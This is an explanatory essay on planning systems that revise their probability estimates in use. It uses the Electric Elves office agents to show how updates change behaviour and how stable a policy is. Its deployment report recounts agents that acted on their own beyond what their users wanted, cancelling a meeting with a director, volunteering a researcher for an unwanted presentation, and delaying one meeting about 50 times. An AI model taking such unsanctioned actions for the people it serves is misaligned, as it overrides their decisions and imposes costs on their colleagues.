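# Predictability versus performance in decision systems that update their own probability estimates

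## The conflict and the concepts needed to follow it

A decision system that plans under uncertainty uses probabilities, such as the chance that a shopper buys the product on the screen or that a colleague answers a message within five minutes. Many systems start with the designer's estimates, revise them by counting what happens during use, and then plan again. Better estimates can improve the system's decisions, but they also change what it does, and people may have formed habits around its earlier behavior.

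An office assistant program manages its user's meetings. For months, whenever she was running late, it asked her five minutes before the start whether to move the meeting. Then one day it postponed a meeting by 15 minutes without asking. She had left its last two questions unanswered, which lowered its estimate of the chance that she would answer within five minutes from 0.53 to 0.48. At 0.48, the expected benefit of asking no longer justified the wait, so the program's behavior changed even though nobody had reprogrammed it. The user, who had counted on being asked, was already in the corridor and would have been only two minutes late.

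### The assistant as a Markov decision process

The usual model for such a program is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state is a situation as the model describes it, and an action is something the system can do there. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action. The reward is a number attached to taking an action in a state. It comes from outside the mathematics. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that somebody has to write the reward function to encourage the behaviour they want.

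Four states are enough for the meeting assistant. The meeting is Open while nobody has decided whether to move it. After a question it becomes Answered or Unanswered, and finally Closed. The rewards below are illustrative.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | ask the user | Answered | p | −1 |
| Open | ask the user | Unanswered | 1 − p | −1 |
| Open | move the meeting | Closed | 1 | 6 |
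| Answered | do as she says | Closed | 1 | 10 |
| Unanswered | move the meeting | Closed | 1 | 4 |

Asking subtracts 1 from the outcome's value because it interrupts her. Her decision is worth 10, since she knows better than the program when she will arrive. Moving the meeting without asking is worth 6. Moving it after she doesn't reply is worth only 4, because the others have already waited five minutes.

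The response probability p is the chance that a person answers a request for a decision within a given time. The model uses it as a transition probability, in much the same way as a real system called the Electric Elves, a team of office assistants that ran at a University of Southern California institute in 2000. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the MDP behind that system, which divides time into steps. The chance of an answer during a step is the area under the user's response-time curve between the start and end of that step, and the remainder is the chance of no answer.

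A policy is the rule that gives the system's action in every state. Only Open offers a choice here, so there are two policies to compare, one that asks and one that moves the meeting at once. Larger models need an algorithm, and the standard one is value iteration. It gives every state a provisional value, then recomputes each value from those of the states that can follow:

V_new(s) = max over a of ( R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_old(s′) )

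R(s, a) is the reward and P(s′ | s, a) the transition probability. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (This meeting is over within minutes, so γ can be 1.)

Suppose p is 10/19, or about 0.526, and every value starts at zero. After the first sweep, Answered is worth 10 and Unanswered is worth 4. Open is worth 6, because moving the meeting gives an immediate reward of 6, while asking is worth −1 when the values of Answered and Unanswered are still zero. The second sweep uses their new values, which raises the value of asking to −1 + 0.526 × 10 + 0.474 × 4, or about 6.16. A third sweep changes nothing. The policy is to ask, because asking is worth slightly more than moving.

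### Updating the estimate from counts

The assistant estimates the probability of a timely answer as 10/19, or 0.53, because it has sent 19 questions and received 10 answers in time. If the next two questions get no answer in time, the estimate falls to 10/21, or 0.48. Rerunning value iteration with this estimate gives asking a value of 5.86, while moving the meeting is still worth 6, so the policy changes to moving the meeting.

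Online updating means re-estimating probabilities from new observations while the system is in use, then planning again with the new estimates. A policy switch is an update after which the system acts differently in at least one state. Most updates are not policy switches. For example, if the same two silences had followed 15 answers to 19 questions, the estimate would have dropped from 0.79 to 0.71 and the assistant would have kept asking.

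Performance means a policy's expected total reward under the true probabilities. These are unknown, so value iteration maximises expected reward under the estimates instead. If the user's true response probability is 0.4, asking is worth 5.4 and the switch gains 0.6 a meeting. If it is 0.6, asking is worth 6.6 and the switch loses 0.6 a meeting. Two silences in a row don't show which of these users the assistant has, since a user who answers 60% of the time will ignore two successive questions about one time in six.

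The error may also be hard to undo. An assistant that has stopped asking receives no more answers or silences, so its tally stays at 10 in 21 permanently. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, note that in general a system's policy shapes the data it collects, and so what it can learn. One simple remedy in Murphy's overview is to take a random action occasionally. Here, the assistant would sometimes ask a question that its current plan does not call for.

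The Bayesian form of the update adds prior counts, which are imaginary observations that represent what the designer believed beforehand. With a prior of α answers and β silences, x real answers in n questions give an average estimate of (α + x)/(α + β + n). When a step has more than two possible outcomes, the same arithmetic uses one count for each combination of state, action and next state. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) notes that a prior count of 1 for every outcome is a common choice when nothing better is known. For the meeting assistant, that prior gives 11/21 (0.52) before the two silences and 11/23 (0.48) after them, and the policy still switches. A heavier prior of 30 answers and 20 silences gives 0.58 and then 0.56, and the policy does not switch. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count this as one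 advantage of a prior, since it keeps a few data points from pulling the estimate away from the truth. The heavier prior would also make the assistant slower to adapt if the user really had stopped answering.

### Predictability, stability, determinism and accuracy

It is tempting to say that the assistant became unpredictable because it changed. That runs together several properties which can come apart.

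Predictability is how well a user who knows the system's past behaviour can anticipate its next action. It depends on the person as well as the system, so the same assistant may be predictable to its user and baffling to her colleagues. Roboticists use narrower terms. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) starts from the gap between what a person knows about a robot and the model or plan the robot acts on, and distinguishes three ways of dealing with it. Legible behaviour lets an observer work out the goal. Explicable behaviour matches what the observer expected. Predictability in the narrow sense, as *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines it, is the observer's ability to predict the rest of a course of action after seeing its beginning. The user in the corridor could have named the assistant's goal, but the switch went against the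 expectation she had formed over months of meetings, so in these terms it was mainly a failure of explicability. The wider definition is more useful for a system that people use every day, because they extrapolate from its whole history rather than from the first half of a single plan.

A system is stable across an update if it takes the same action in the same state before and after. This definition doesn't depend on what anyone observes, so a perfectly stable assistant can still surprise people who cannot see the state it responds to. For example, an assistant might have a fixed policy of asking the user before moving a meeting if she is at her desk, and moving it without asking if her phone's location shows she is outside the building. A colleague in the meeting room who doesn't know where she is would see the assistant ask on Monday and move the meeting on Tuesday for no visible reason.

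In an extreme version of this case, it is unclear what counts as a change. A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the counts in the state. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes them as a memory of past experience, and the designer can build the enlarged model before the system has observed any transitions. A policy for that model already contains an action for "Open, with 10 answers in 19" and another for "Open, with 10 answers in 21". On this description, the assistant that stopped asking never changed its policy, but applied the same fixed rule in a new state. The description is correct but doesn't help the user, who sees an open meeting both times and has not been keeping a tally. For stability to matter to her, it has to refer to states she can tell apart.

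A policy can change and still be predictable. Suppose a notice on Friday tells the user that from Monday the assistant will move meetings without asking. If she reads the notice, she can predict how the assistant's behaviour will change.

Determinism is a narrower, technical property, meaning that a policy picks a single action in each situation, without chance. The assistant in the example was deterministic throughout, yet it surprised its user. A policy that involves some chance can be easier to predict. Under the rule that Murphy calls ε-greedy, a system takes the best-looking action except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks at random. With two actions and ε at 0.1, a user who always predicts the best-looking action will be right 95% of the time, as long as the same action keeps looking best.

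Finally, accuracy is how close the estimates are to the true probabilities. An assistant whose estimate stays at 0.9 whatever happens will ask before every meeting. That estimate is badly wrong for a user who answers half the time, yet she can always predict when the assistant will ask. Updating is meant to improve accuracy, but the trouble in the corridor could have arisen even if the new estimate had been exactly right.

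### What the reward function leaves out

Online updating aims at a policy with a higher expected reward, but the user has learned to predict the old policy. She knows when the question comes, has stopped sending word in advance because the question would come anyway, and may have worked out that she can ignore it when she is nearly there. A policy switch makes this knowledge less useful in every state where the new action differs from the old, and the size of her loss need not be related to the size of the gain. If 10/21 is her true response probability, the assistant's switch gains 0.14 points per meeting. If the surprise causes her and her colleagues a one-time loss equivalent to 2 points, it takes fourteen meetings to make up for it.

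A standard planner never compares its current action with what it used to do in the same situation. Murphy observes that most work in the field assumes a reward that depends only on the current state and action, or at most on the latest transition. Such a reward can't reflect whether the system used to act differently.

The reward function of the Electric Elves was detailed but had the same gap. It had terms for the quality of the user's decision, the time colleagues spent waiting and the success of the meeting, and it penalised each message. Scerri and colleagues also included a penalty for moving a meeting away from the time the team had originally expected. That penalty covered expectations about the meeting, but no term covered what people had come to expect of the assistant.

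A model that tracks attendance can correct some of this loss. If the user keeps missing meetings that the assistant has moved, the model will lower its estimate of how well moving works, and the policy may switch back. But this correction comes after the damage, and it covers only damage that the model has states for, which excludes the minutes she now spends checking her calendar before she leaves her desk.

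The designer therefore has to add the investment by hand. The simplest way is to subtract a penalty c whenever the action differs from the one the old policy would have taken in that state. With c at 0.5, the value of moving the meeting falls from 6 to 5.5, so asking, at 5.86, is again the better action, and the two silences do not change the decision. But after a few weeks the user is used to the new behaviour and would be startled by the old one, so a permanent penalty protects a habit she no longer has. To follow her expectations, the state would need to record what she has seen recently. Someone must also choose c, which cannot be calculated from the tally of answers and silences. Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid or require particular actions, which protects an expectation without assigning it a numerical value.

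## A deployment report: the Electric Elves office assistants

The Electric Elves were a real version of the meeting assistant, and they ran long enough for people to form habits around them. From June 2000, members of a research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute each had a software agent running day and night, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user through her calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver connected to a handheld computer. When she looked likely to miss the start of a meeting, Friday could message her to ask whether to delay the meeting, cancel it or let the others begin without her. It could also decide for itself and inform the other agents, which told their users. The agents also ordered lunch, posted their users' whereabouts on a web page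 and ran auctions to choose the speaker for research meetings.

Scerri and colleagues counted ten users and nearly 700 monitored meetings between June and December 2000, with fewer than 20 meetings for some people and more than 250 for others. About half of most users' meetings were delayed, including regular meetings that people cancelled because they were travelling. The agents usually made at least half of the delays on their own. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) reports a higher total of 1,128 monitored meetings but a lower share of changes, with 285 meetings rescheduled, 230 of them automatically. The two counts may define a meeting differently, since a meeting with four users becomes four meetings if each agent's record counts separately. Spread over the nine users mentioned in *Electric Elves*, 230 automatic changes in seven months come to a little under one a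 week for each person, which is frequent enough for a user to form expectations but slow for collecting data on her.

### Learned rules and a five-minute timeout

The first version of Friday learned rules with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees from examples, and did no planning. A decision tree is a series of tests on the situation, such as where the user is and how many people are due at the meeting, that ends in a choice of action. Whenever a decision came up, each agent recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether she would want it to make such decisions alone in future. From these examples it learned one tree to predict her choice and another to predict whether she wanted a say.

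*Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip* (Scerri, Tambe and colleagues, 2000) describes a two-week trial of this design with five people and their real calendars. C4.5 kept learning throughout, and each agent applied the new rules to its next prediction, so the system was revising itself in use, although it revised rules rather than probabilities. Two of the more experienced users had opposite results. One agent made no further errors after ten meetings, and its user gave it full autonomy. The other kept making errors, apparently because its user chose a different remedy for almost every meeting, and she gave it no autonomy. These two users supplied only 20 and 10 data points, very few for a tree that tests a dozen attributes. The trial measured how well the agents predicted their users, but not how well the users could predict their agents.

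A different problem soon appeared. When the second tree left a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for her answer while her colleagues sat in the meeting room. The builders added a time limit, so that the agent acted on its own if she didn't answer within five minutes. They then ran the system around the clock, and Scerri and colleagues list four dramatic failures.

Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five-minute timeout expired and it had to choose an action. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give, after another timeout and another rule drawn from too few examples. In the remaining failure, one agent delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, for a total of about four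 hours.

That last agent applied its learned rule correctly and took the same action in the same situation every time. After the tenth delay, anyone in the meeting could have predicted the eleventh. The agent did well by the definitions of stability and predictability, but it performed terribly because the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else and the agent planned only five minutes ahead. A long record of consistent behaviour is worth little to users if the behaviour is this bad, and it would be odd to count replacing the agent as a loss to them.

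The timeout failures are easier to understand with some figures for how quickly people answered. Scerri and colleagues put the average response time at five minutes when the question appeared on the user's workstation and an hour when it went to her handheld. People took about two days to decide whether they wanted to give a presentation. If answers arrive at a constant rate, which is the assumption that Scerri and colleagues make when they compare strategies, the chance of an answer within t minutes is

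F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average response time. A five-minute limit then gets an answer 63% of the time at the workstation and 8% of the time by handheld. For presentations it gets one less than 0.2% of the time, so Friday was in effect volunteering people without asking them. Scerri and colleagues thought C4.5 might eventually have learned rules for all these cases, but only from a very large amount of training data.

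### Handing a decision over and taking it back

In the builders' second design, the agent also decided how long to wait for a reply. The general problem is called adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides for itself by transferring control of a decision to someone else. Earlier systems had mostly made a single choice between asking and acting. For example, LookOut, a calendar assistant from 1999, weighed the value of acting against the value of opening a dialogue with its user, but did not account for the user failing to reply in time.

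Scerri and colleagues replaced the single choice with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of transfers and changes to the arrangements with other people. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide and then lets the agent decide, which is the old timeout. D stands for a change of arrangements, such as telling everyone that the meeting will start 15 minutes late. HDA therefore means asking the user, postponing the meeting if she doesn't answer, and deciding without her if she still hasn't answered.

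To compare strategies, the agent needs four things: the quality of each party's decision, the response-time curve, the cost of keeping people waiting, and the cost and benefit of changing the arrangements. If the quality of a decision doesn't depend on when it comes, the expected value of asking and then deciding at time T is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) · (Q_user − W(t)) dt + (1 − F(T)) · (Q_agent − W(T))

Here p(t) is the response-time curve, and F(T), the area under it up to T, is the probability that the user responds by T. Q_user and Q_agent are the expected values of a decision by the user and by the agent. W(t) is the loss from leaving the others without a decision until time t. The first term covers the cases in which the user answers by T, and the second covers those in which she doesn't.

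The agent should take back control once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user's decision is worth 6 points more than Friday's, that each minute of waiting loses 1 point, and that she takes five minutes on average to answer. If her response rate is constant, the expected remaining wait is always five minutes, however long she has already been silent. The expected loss from waiting is then 5 points, so Friday should keep waiting. When colleagues fill the meeting room and each minute loses 2 points, the expected loss rises to 10 and Friday should decide. If she has only her handheld and takes an hour on average to answer, Friday should not ask her at all.

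Postponing the meeting is most useful when the response rate is moderate. If she hardly ever answers, the extra time is wasted, and if she usually answers at once, there is little need for it. So as the agent's estimate of the response rate rises, it can move from acting alone to postponing the meeting, and then to simply asking her.

Scerri and colleagues used rough estimates of response times and costs to calculate the value of several strategies for the Electric Elves. The table omits the strategy of asking and waiting indefinitely, which had a negative value in every case, as low as −277 in the mildest one.

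| Meeting | User's location | Decide at once | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user active | Office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, user active | Away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Small, user active | Meeting place | 14.8 | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Large, user passive | Office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user passive | Away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
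| Large, user passive | Meeting place | 14.5 | 25.1 | 23.5 |

Asking and then deciding is the best strategy or close to it in every row, and it is much better than deciding at once unless the user is away and has little part in the meeting. But in four of the six rows, the two best strategies are within 0.15 points of each other. The planner picks whichever scores higher, and a slightly different estimate could reverse the order. Choosing correctly between them gains very little, but one strategy may postpone a meeting that the other leaves alone, and everyone invited will notice that.

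### The model of one meeting

A Markov decision process let Friday choose among these strategies as the situation changed. The model for one meeting had 2,800 states, most of them the result of dividing time into very small steps. Each state recorded who had control of the decision, whether the user had replied, when the meeting was originally due, how far off it was now, its status, and where the user was. Friday could ask the user, wait, delay the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user would or would not attend.

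Chalupsky and colleagues describe one policy the planner produced. If the user has not arrived five minutes before the meeting starts, Friday asks her what to do. If she has not arrived by the start, it waits. If she is still missing five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking her again. A user could learn this sequence after a few late arrivals without knowing about the 2,800 states behind it.

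The transition probabilities came from estimates of how likely the user was to answer during the next time step and how likely she was to move from one place to another, such as from her office to the meeting room. The chance of an answer depended heavily on how Friday could reach her. The model had no direct measure of when she intended to arrive, so it used her location as a clue. It also assumed that her answers were correct. If she asked for 15 more minutes, Friday planned as though she would be there in 15 minutes.

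The rewards addressed the earlier failures directly. Each further delay of the same meeting carried a larger penalty, and the fourth carried an infinite one, so one long delay was a better plan than several short ones. The penalty for a wrong cancellation was large enough that Friday would ask before risking one. According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated any of the four failures after the change. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary. They don't claim the decisions were optimal, which they say is hard to determine because user feedback is subjective. They also checked how much the policies shifted when the settings changed.

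This improvement came from a new design rather than from online updating. Much of it would have appeared even if the builders had fixed the probabilities on the first day, because the new version could account for the harm caused by waiting and could plan ahead, which the first version could not. Several people began sustained daily use only after the new version was in place, so users mostly formed their habits around an assistant that already worked reasonably well.

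In one part of the system, a simple fixed rule sacrificed little performance. The agents used another MDP to decide when to close the auction for a speaker. The builders noticed that conditions hardly varied between auctions, so they replaced it with three lines of code that always followed the same strategy. They tested the replacement on the logs of three past auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining, and the short rule would have closed them with 26%, 20% and 23%. Scerri and colleagues describe these differences as a matter of hours, in auctions that ran for days. Three auctions are a small test, but they suggest that frequent replanning helps most where conditions vary, as they did for a user moving between her office and the street.

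### Learned probabilities and the users' habits

The builders could set the model's probabilities by hand or let the system learn some of them. Chalupsky and colleagues say that the MDP version could learn some probabilities, such as the chance that a user would arrive on time, and that they planned to extend this so that each agent could fit its own user better. Scerri and colleagues were more cautious, pointing out that an agent might need an arbitrarily large number of interactions to learn what its user could have told it directly. This was one of their reasons for letting users impose constraints.

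In *Electric Elves*, a later retrospective, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) list adjustable autonomy, privacy and office social norms among the subjects the project taught them most about. Learning makes adjustable autonomy harder because a new estimate can change an agent's behaviour after its user has adjusted to it, and the change may disconcert her even if the new behaviour is better.

The waiting example shows how this could happen. Suppose the user has answered 20 questions in an average of five minutes. Friday asks her before it moves a meeting, because waiting is expected to lose 5 points and her judgement is worth 6. Then she leaves for lunch without noticing a question, and answers it after 47 minutes. Her average over 21 questions is now seven minutes, which raises the expected loss to 7 points, so Friday stops asking and decides for itself. If seven minutes is her true average,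 the change gains 1 point per meeting. From her side, an assistant that had consulted her for months has stopped because of one missed question. At the rate meetings came up in this office, it could take her weeks to work out the new rule.

It is hard to tell whether this happened to the users of the Electric Elves. The accounts by Scerri and colleagues and by Chalupsky and colleagues do not report how often learning changed an agent's behaviour, how much the changes surprised users, or how much time users lost. They also do not describe a comparison group whose agents kept their original probabilities, or compare changes made with and without notice.

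The users also belonged to the group that built the system. Several were authors of its papers, and two are named in the list of failures. They knew that their agents planned with estimated probabilities, so an update that surprised them would probably puzzle a user who had never heard of transition probabilities at least as much. But people watch what they build closely, so these users may have noticed changes that ordinary office workers would have ignored. The published record has too little detail to show which of these two biases was stronger.

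The agents also changed for reasons other than learning. Chalupsky and colleagues note that the builders interrupted the service for bug fixes and enhancements. If a user's agent began to postpone meetings earlier than before, she could not easily tell whether it had learned something about her or a colleague had edited its code. This hardly affects the question of whether change disturbs people, but it makes it harder to tell how much of any disturbance comes from online updating.

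There is better evidence that users adapted to the agents in the first place. Scerri and colleagues report that some people preferred to come to meetings a minute or two early, in case their agent decided that they were late and delayed the meeting. They had worked out what Friday was tracking and changed their behaviour to control it. For a user with 250 monitored meetings, arriving two minutes early each time would add up to more than eight hours, though this may have benefited the other attendees. The report is an anecdote without numbers, but it describes what people did rather than how they felt.

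Group members had also almost stopped emailing each other to say they were running late, because the agents did it for them. Scerri and colleagues rightly count this among the system's successes, but it also meant that the office no longer had those emails as a fallback. If an update made Friday slower to announce delays, a person who had stopped writing them might leave six colleagues waiting, whereas in May 2000 she would have sent a message herself.

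These habits also complicate the agent's learning. A user might come early because her agent is quick to postpone meetings. The agent detects her in the room at the start of every meeting, so it raises its estimate of the chance that she arrives on time. That estimate is accurate, but only for the current policy. With the higher estimate, the agent can wait longer before postponing a meeting. If she notices, she may stop coming early, and some of her meetings will then begin without her. The estimate falls and the agent goes back to postponing quickly, just after she has got used to having more time.

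## Analysis and simulation: how a small change in an estimate changes behaviour

The published accounts of the Electric Elves do not make clear how often a new estimate changed what an agent did. A model can show when such a change will happen and how much reward depends on it.

The meeting assistant needs one simplification. Let α be the value of the meeting when the assistant moves it on its own, and β its value when the user decides. (Both are now points of reward, not the prior counts that these letters stood for earlier.) A question costs w, which covers the interruption and the delay, whether or not she answers. If she answers with probability p, and the assistant moves the meeting when she doesn't, then

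value of asking = pβ + (1 − p)α − w

value of acting alone = α

Asking is better when its expected benefit, p(β − α), exceeds its cost. The assistant should therefore ask only if

p > w / (β − α)

With β = 10, α = 6 and w = 2, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Response probability | Value of asking | Value of moving the meeting | Better action | Loss from the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.200 | 6 | ask | 1.200 |
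| 10/19 (0.526) | 6.105 | 6 | ask | 0.105 |
| 10/21 (0.476) | 5.905 | 6 | move | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 4.400 | 6 | move | 1.600 |

Two unanswered questions lower the estimate from 10/19 to 10/21, so the assistant stops asking. If 10/21 is the user's true response probability, an assistant that kept asking would lose about 0.095 points per decision, less than 2% of the meeting's value. With a user who answers one question in ten, it would lose 1.6 points, nearly 17 times as much. Both users see the assistant stop asking, and neither can tell from that how much the change matters.

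The loss from the wrong action is (β − α) times the distance between the true probability and the threshold. Switching actions after a small revision therefore can't gain much, because the old and new estimates lie on opposite sides of the threshold and the new one can't be further past it than the size of the revision. Here the revision is 0.05, so the gain is at most about 0.2 points per decision, even if the new estimate is exactly right.

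### A late reversal can change an earlier action

Value iteration works backwards from the end of a plan, so a new value for the last decision also affects the earlier choices that lead to it. Suppose the assistant can extend the room booking by 15 minutes each morning. This subtracts 0.95 points because other groups want the room. If the assistant later moves the meeting, the outcome is worth 7 instead of 6, because nobody has to look for another room.

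After the assistant extends the booking, asking is worth 10p + 7(1 − p) − 2 and moving the meeting is worth 7, so asking is better only if p is above 0.67, up from 0.5. Both estimates, 10/19 and 10/21, are below 0.67. An assistant that extends the booking will therefore move the meeting without asking, and the plan is worth 7 − 0.95 = 6.05.

At 10/19, leaving the booking alone and asking later is worth 6.105, which is slightly better. At 10/21, that plan is worth 5.905, and leaving the booking alone and then moving the meeting is worth 6, so the assistant extends the booking. Two missed questions have now changed two actions, so the user gets no question before the meeting, and hours earlier another group finds that the room is no longer free. That group has nothing to do with how she answers messages, and the assistant has collected no new data about room bookings.

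The morning decision has its own threshold at 0.5125, where asking is worth 6.05. Extending the booking early also affects how the assistant responds to new data. If several quick answers raise the estimate to 0.6 during the morning, an assistant that has already extended the booking still won't ask that day, although it would have asked if it hadn't extended the booking.

### Values change smoothly and policies jump

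The same pattern holds in any MDP with finitely many states and actions. The expected reward of a fixed policy over a set number of steps is a sum of products of probabilities and rewards, so a slight change in the probabilities changes the expected reward only slightly. This is also true over infinitely many steps if the discount factor is below 1, because distant rewards then count for almost nothing.

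A finite MDP has a finite number of deterministic policies, though two actions in each of 20 states already give just over a million. Each policy's value changes continuously with the probabilities. The optimal value is the maximum of these finitely many values, so it also changes continuously. The optimal policy stays the same throughout a region of possible probabilities and changes at the border, where two policies tie.

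In the ask-or-act example, the only probability is p, and the border is the single point 0.5. The optimal value stays at 6 up to that point and then rises with a slope of 4. The value doesn't jump at the border, but the optimal action switches from moving the meeting to asking. With more parameters, the borders become lines or surfaces. Scerri and colleagues plotted the values of two strategies for different response speeds and waiting costs. One strategy was to ask and wait indefinitely, and the other was to ask, postpone and then decide. Each was better in one part of the graph.

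Continuity depends on discounting or a fixed number of steps. Kearns and Singh (2002) show why with an example in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. A system starts in a state that gives no reward and, at each step, has a small probability Δ of moving permanently to a state that gives reward R at each step. If Δ is above zero, however small, the average reward over unlimited time is R. If Δ is exactly zero, the average is zero. Over a fixed number of steps there is no such jump, because the move takes about 1/Δ steps. The assistant doesn't have this problem because meetings end, but estimates of exactly zero need care in a system that plans for a long-run average, since simple counting without a prior gives that estimate to anything that hasn't happened yet.

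### How much reward a wrong probability can cost

A result known as the simulation lemma limits how far errors in a model can distort the value of a policy. Kearns and Singh compare a true MDP with an estimated one that has the same states and actions. Suppose every transition probability and every expected reward in the estimate is within η of its true value. Let N be the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest total reward possible in T steps. If

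η ≤ constant × (ε / (N · T · G))²

then the value of any policy in the estimated model is within ε of its true value. The constants in Kearns and Singh's proof work out at about 1/144.

The lemma assumes that the system can observe its state and that expected rewards lie between zero and a known maximum, Rmax. With discounting, T must be at least (1/(1 − γ)) · log(Rmax/(ε(1 − γ))), so that discounted rewards after step T total at most ε. Without discounting, the lemma covers only policies whose average reward settles to within ε/2 of its long-run value by step T.

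The proof treats rare transitions, those with probability at most √η, separately. The chance of taking any of them in T steps is at most √η · N · T, so they contribute little to the total. Every other transition has a true probability above √η, so an error of η changes it by a fraction of at most √η, and the product over T steps stays close to its true value. The bound contains a square because the proof separates rare transitions from common ones in this way.

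The estimated model can overstate the value of the policy that looks best by at most ε, and understate the value of the truly best policy by at most ε. Planning with the estimated model therefore loses at most 2ε compared with following the truly best policy.

The guarantee is very cautious. The meeting can be modelled as a problem with four states, two steps and a maximum total reward of 8. To keep the error in a policy's value below 0.1 points, the lemma requires probabilities accurate to about 0.00000002, but an error of 0.025 is small enough, because the value of asking changes by 4 points for each unit of p. The required accuracy also increases with the square of the number of states, so the lemma requires estimates 490,000 times as accurate for a model with 2,800 states as for one with four, all else being equal.

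Kearns and Singh also calculate how many observations would give the required accuracy with high probability. The number grows with the fourth power of NTG/ε, so halving the tolerated error takes 16 times as much data. They aimed to prove that the amount of data grows polynomially with the size of the problem, so the figures are a poor guide to how much an office assistant needs in practice. The calculation also requires the system to try every action often enough in each state. An assistant that has stopped asking does not meet this requirement.

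A more recent form of the lemma is an exact equation, and it gives a much tighter bound. In lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes it as

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π

Q^π is the value of taking a given action and then following policy π, V^π is the value of following π from the start, and a hat marks quantities from the estimated model. I is the identity matrix. The factor (P − P̂)V^π is the error in the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over the states that the estimated model predicts, with less weight on later ones. The total error is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest one-step error, so halving the errors in the probabilities halves this bound. In the meeting example, the one-step error is 4 times the error in p, which matches the slope of the graph.

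Both forms limit the loss of reward but not the number of actions that change. Suppose 1,000 states depend on the same response probability, and the best action in each leads by only 0.01 points. A tiny revision to that probability could change the best action in all 1,000 states while barely reducing the reward in any of them. The policy is certain to stay the same only if the best action in every state leads by more than twice the largest possible error in the values.

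### Sampling noise and repeated reversals

When the true probability is near a border, chance variation in the data can make the assistant switch back and forth. This can happen only if new data keeps arriving after the assistant stops asking about meetings, so suppose it also counts the user's answers to other questions, such as what she wants for lunch.

When the user has answered 10 of its 21 questions, the system moves meetings without asking. The user then quickly answers two questions about lunch, which raises the tally to 12 in 23, or 0.52, so the system starts asking about meetings again. After two more questions go unanswered, the tally is 12 in 25, or 0.48, and it stops asking, although the user's habits have been the same throughout.

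If she answers exactly half the time, the number of answers minus the number of silences is a random walk, which goes up or down by one with equal probability. An assistant that keeps its current action whenever the two counts are equal will switch policy about 3.5 times, on average, in the first 100 questions and about four more times in the next 300. The switches become rarer as data accumulate but never stop.

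The problem shrinks quickly as the true probability moves away from the border. For a user who answers 80% of the time, the chance that the estimate is below 0.5 after 20 questions is less than one in a thousand. For a user who answers 55% of the time, that chance is 25% after 20 questions, 13% after 100 and 1% after 500.

The typical sampling error after n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true probability is only 0.01 from the threshold, the typical error takes about 2,500 questions to fall to 0.01, which is 48 years at one question a week. Noise causes the most reversals near the threshold, but reversals there have the least effect on reward. In this case, the wrong action loses only 0.04 points per decision.

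Limiting the data to recent events makes the noise permanent. A designer might count only the last 20 questions so that the assistant can follow real changes in a user's habits. For the user who answers 55% of questions, the estimate will then be below the threshold about a quarter of the time for as long as she uses the assistant.

### Sensitivity tests on the Electric Elves

Scerri and colleagues tested how strongly their agents' behaviour depended on the numbers in the model. They varied one number at a time, computed a new policy for all 2,800 states, and counted the states in which the agent would ask the user, delay the meeting, or announce that she would or would not attend.

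Three of the tests varied weights in the reward function. Changing a weight moves the threshold, which can change behaviour in the same way as a new probability estimate. In the ask-or-act example, raising w from 2 to 2.2 moves the threshold to 0.55, so the assistant stops asking a user even though its estimate for that user is still 10/19.

In the test that varied the cost of changing a meeting's arrangements, the agent asked the user most often when the cost was intermediate. When the cost is low, a mistaken delay does little harm, so the agent can decide alone. When the cost is very high, the agent can be confident that it should leave the arrangements as they are. In the formula, the user's advantage β − α is small at both extremes, which raises the threshold for asking. As the cost increased, the agent also delayed fewer meetings and more often announced that the user would not attend.

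The penalty for keeping colleagues waiting produced a similar peak, but for a different reason at the upper end. There the agent's own judgement was poor, but the penalty for waiting for the user's reply had become too large. The agent also delayed the meeting in more states, all of them after two earlier delays. A third delay became worthwhile despite its own penalty when the alternative was to leave people sitting in the meeting room.

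The policy was less stable when the researchers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. This value affected both the benefit of important actions and the quality of the agent's own decisions, so the counts changed sharply at some points.

The deployed agents used settings of 2 for changing arrangements, 1 for colleagues' waiting time and 0.25 for the meeting's value without the user. Small changes around these values made little difference. Scerri and colleagues concluded that small errors in the model should not affect users too much, but warned that an application with other settings could be much more sensitive.

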